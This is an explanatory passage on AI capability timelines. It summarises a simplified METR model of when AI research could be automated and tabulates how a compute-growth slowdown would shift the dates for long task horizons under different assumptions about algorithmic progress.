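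METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, replaces the AI Futures Project's 33 settings with 8 and makes the compute slowdown explicit. In the model, compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029. Growth then slows to 2x a year in 2030 and gradually to 1.25x by 2058. Staff double every year until 2029 and then grow 10% a year.

Kwa's median for 99% automation of AI research is still mid-2032. His model assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do, so human labour on those tasks doubles when AI can do half of all tasks and rises a hundredfold when it can do 99%. Labour has a small weight in the model, so even a hundredfold rise multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5. But that gain comes on top of several years of fast compute growth, and most of the progress happens before the slowdown starts.

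The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and Kwa describes the settings as educated guesses. The date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly better models automate more tasks. It depends much less on the relative weight of labour and compute, because both grow quickly. That weight would matter more if compute growth slowed in 2027 while AI could still do only a quarter of the research.

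Kwa thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Progress might hit a wall, for example, if compute and labour growth slowed around 2030, there were no new breakthroughs, and there was nothing else worth scaling up. He apparently doesn't expect a compute slowdown to be enough by itself.

### One slowdown under three assumptions

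Suppose compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, as in the earlier examples, until compute growth falls to 2x a year at the start of 2028. The horizon at 50% reliability is 40 hours at the start of 2027.

After the slowdown, algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year if algorithms are independent of compute, about 2.3x if they are partly coupled (with equal weights and no slowdown in labour), and 1.7x if they are fully coupled. The growth of time horizons falls in proportion to the logarithmic growth of effective compute, by 28%, 39% and 50% in these three cases.

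The table gives dates for horizons of one working year (2,000 hours) and ten working years. It uses two speeds for the period before the slowdown because nobody knows whether the faster trend will last.

| | One year, 7-month doubling | Ten years, 7-month doubling | One year, 3.6-month doubling | Ten years, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | April 2030 | March 2032 | September 2028 | September 2029 |
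| Independent | March 2031 | November 2033 | December 2028 | May 2030 |
| Partly coupled | October 2031 | December 2034 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Fully coupled | August 2032 | June 2036 | May 2029 | May 2031 |

The dates include months only to show the differences between them, and no forecast of this kind is accurate to a month. The calculation also assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. Allowing for the usual lag would make the fully coupled dates up to about seven months earlier and the partly coupled ones about two months earlier.

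On the seven-month trend, the slowdown delays a one-year horizon by 11 months if algorithmic progress is independent of compute and by 28 months if it is fully coupled to compute. On the 3.6-month trend, the one-year horizon arrives so soon after the slowdown begins that the dates under the three coupling assumptions differ by only five months. Switching trends moves the fully coupled date by more than three years, so the choice of trend matters more for this milestone than the choice between coupling and independence. Disagreement about coupling matters most for distant milestones and slow trends.

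Suppose a forecaster halves the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress from the start of 2027, whether or not compute slows. On the seven-month trend, they would expect a one-year horizon in January 2033 if compute slows and in March 2031 if it doesn't. Even without a compute slowdown, their date would be 11 months later than that of forecasters who leave the algorithmic trend unchanged.

When the slowdown starts also matters more under coupling. Each extra year of fast compute growth brings the fully coupled dates forward by a year, but the independent ones by less than five months. So someone who believes in full coupling has much more reason to follow OpenAI's spending plans than someone who thinks algorithms will improve regardless of compute.
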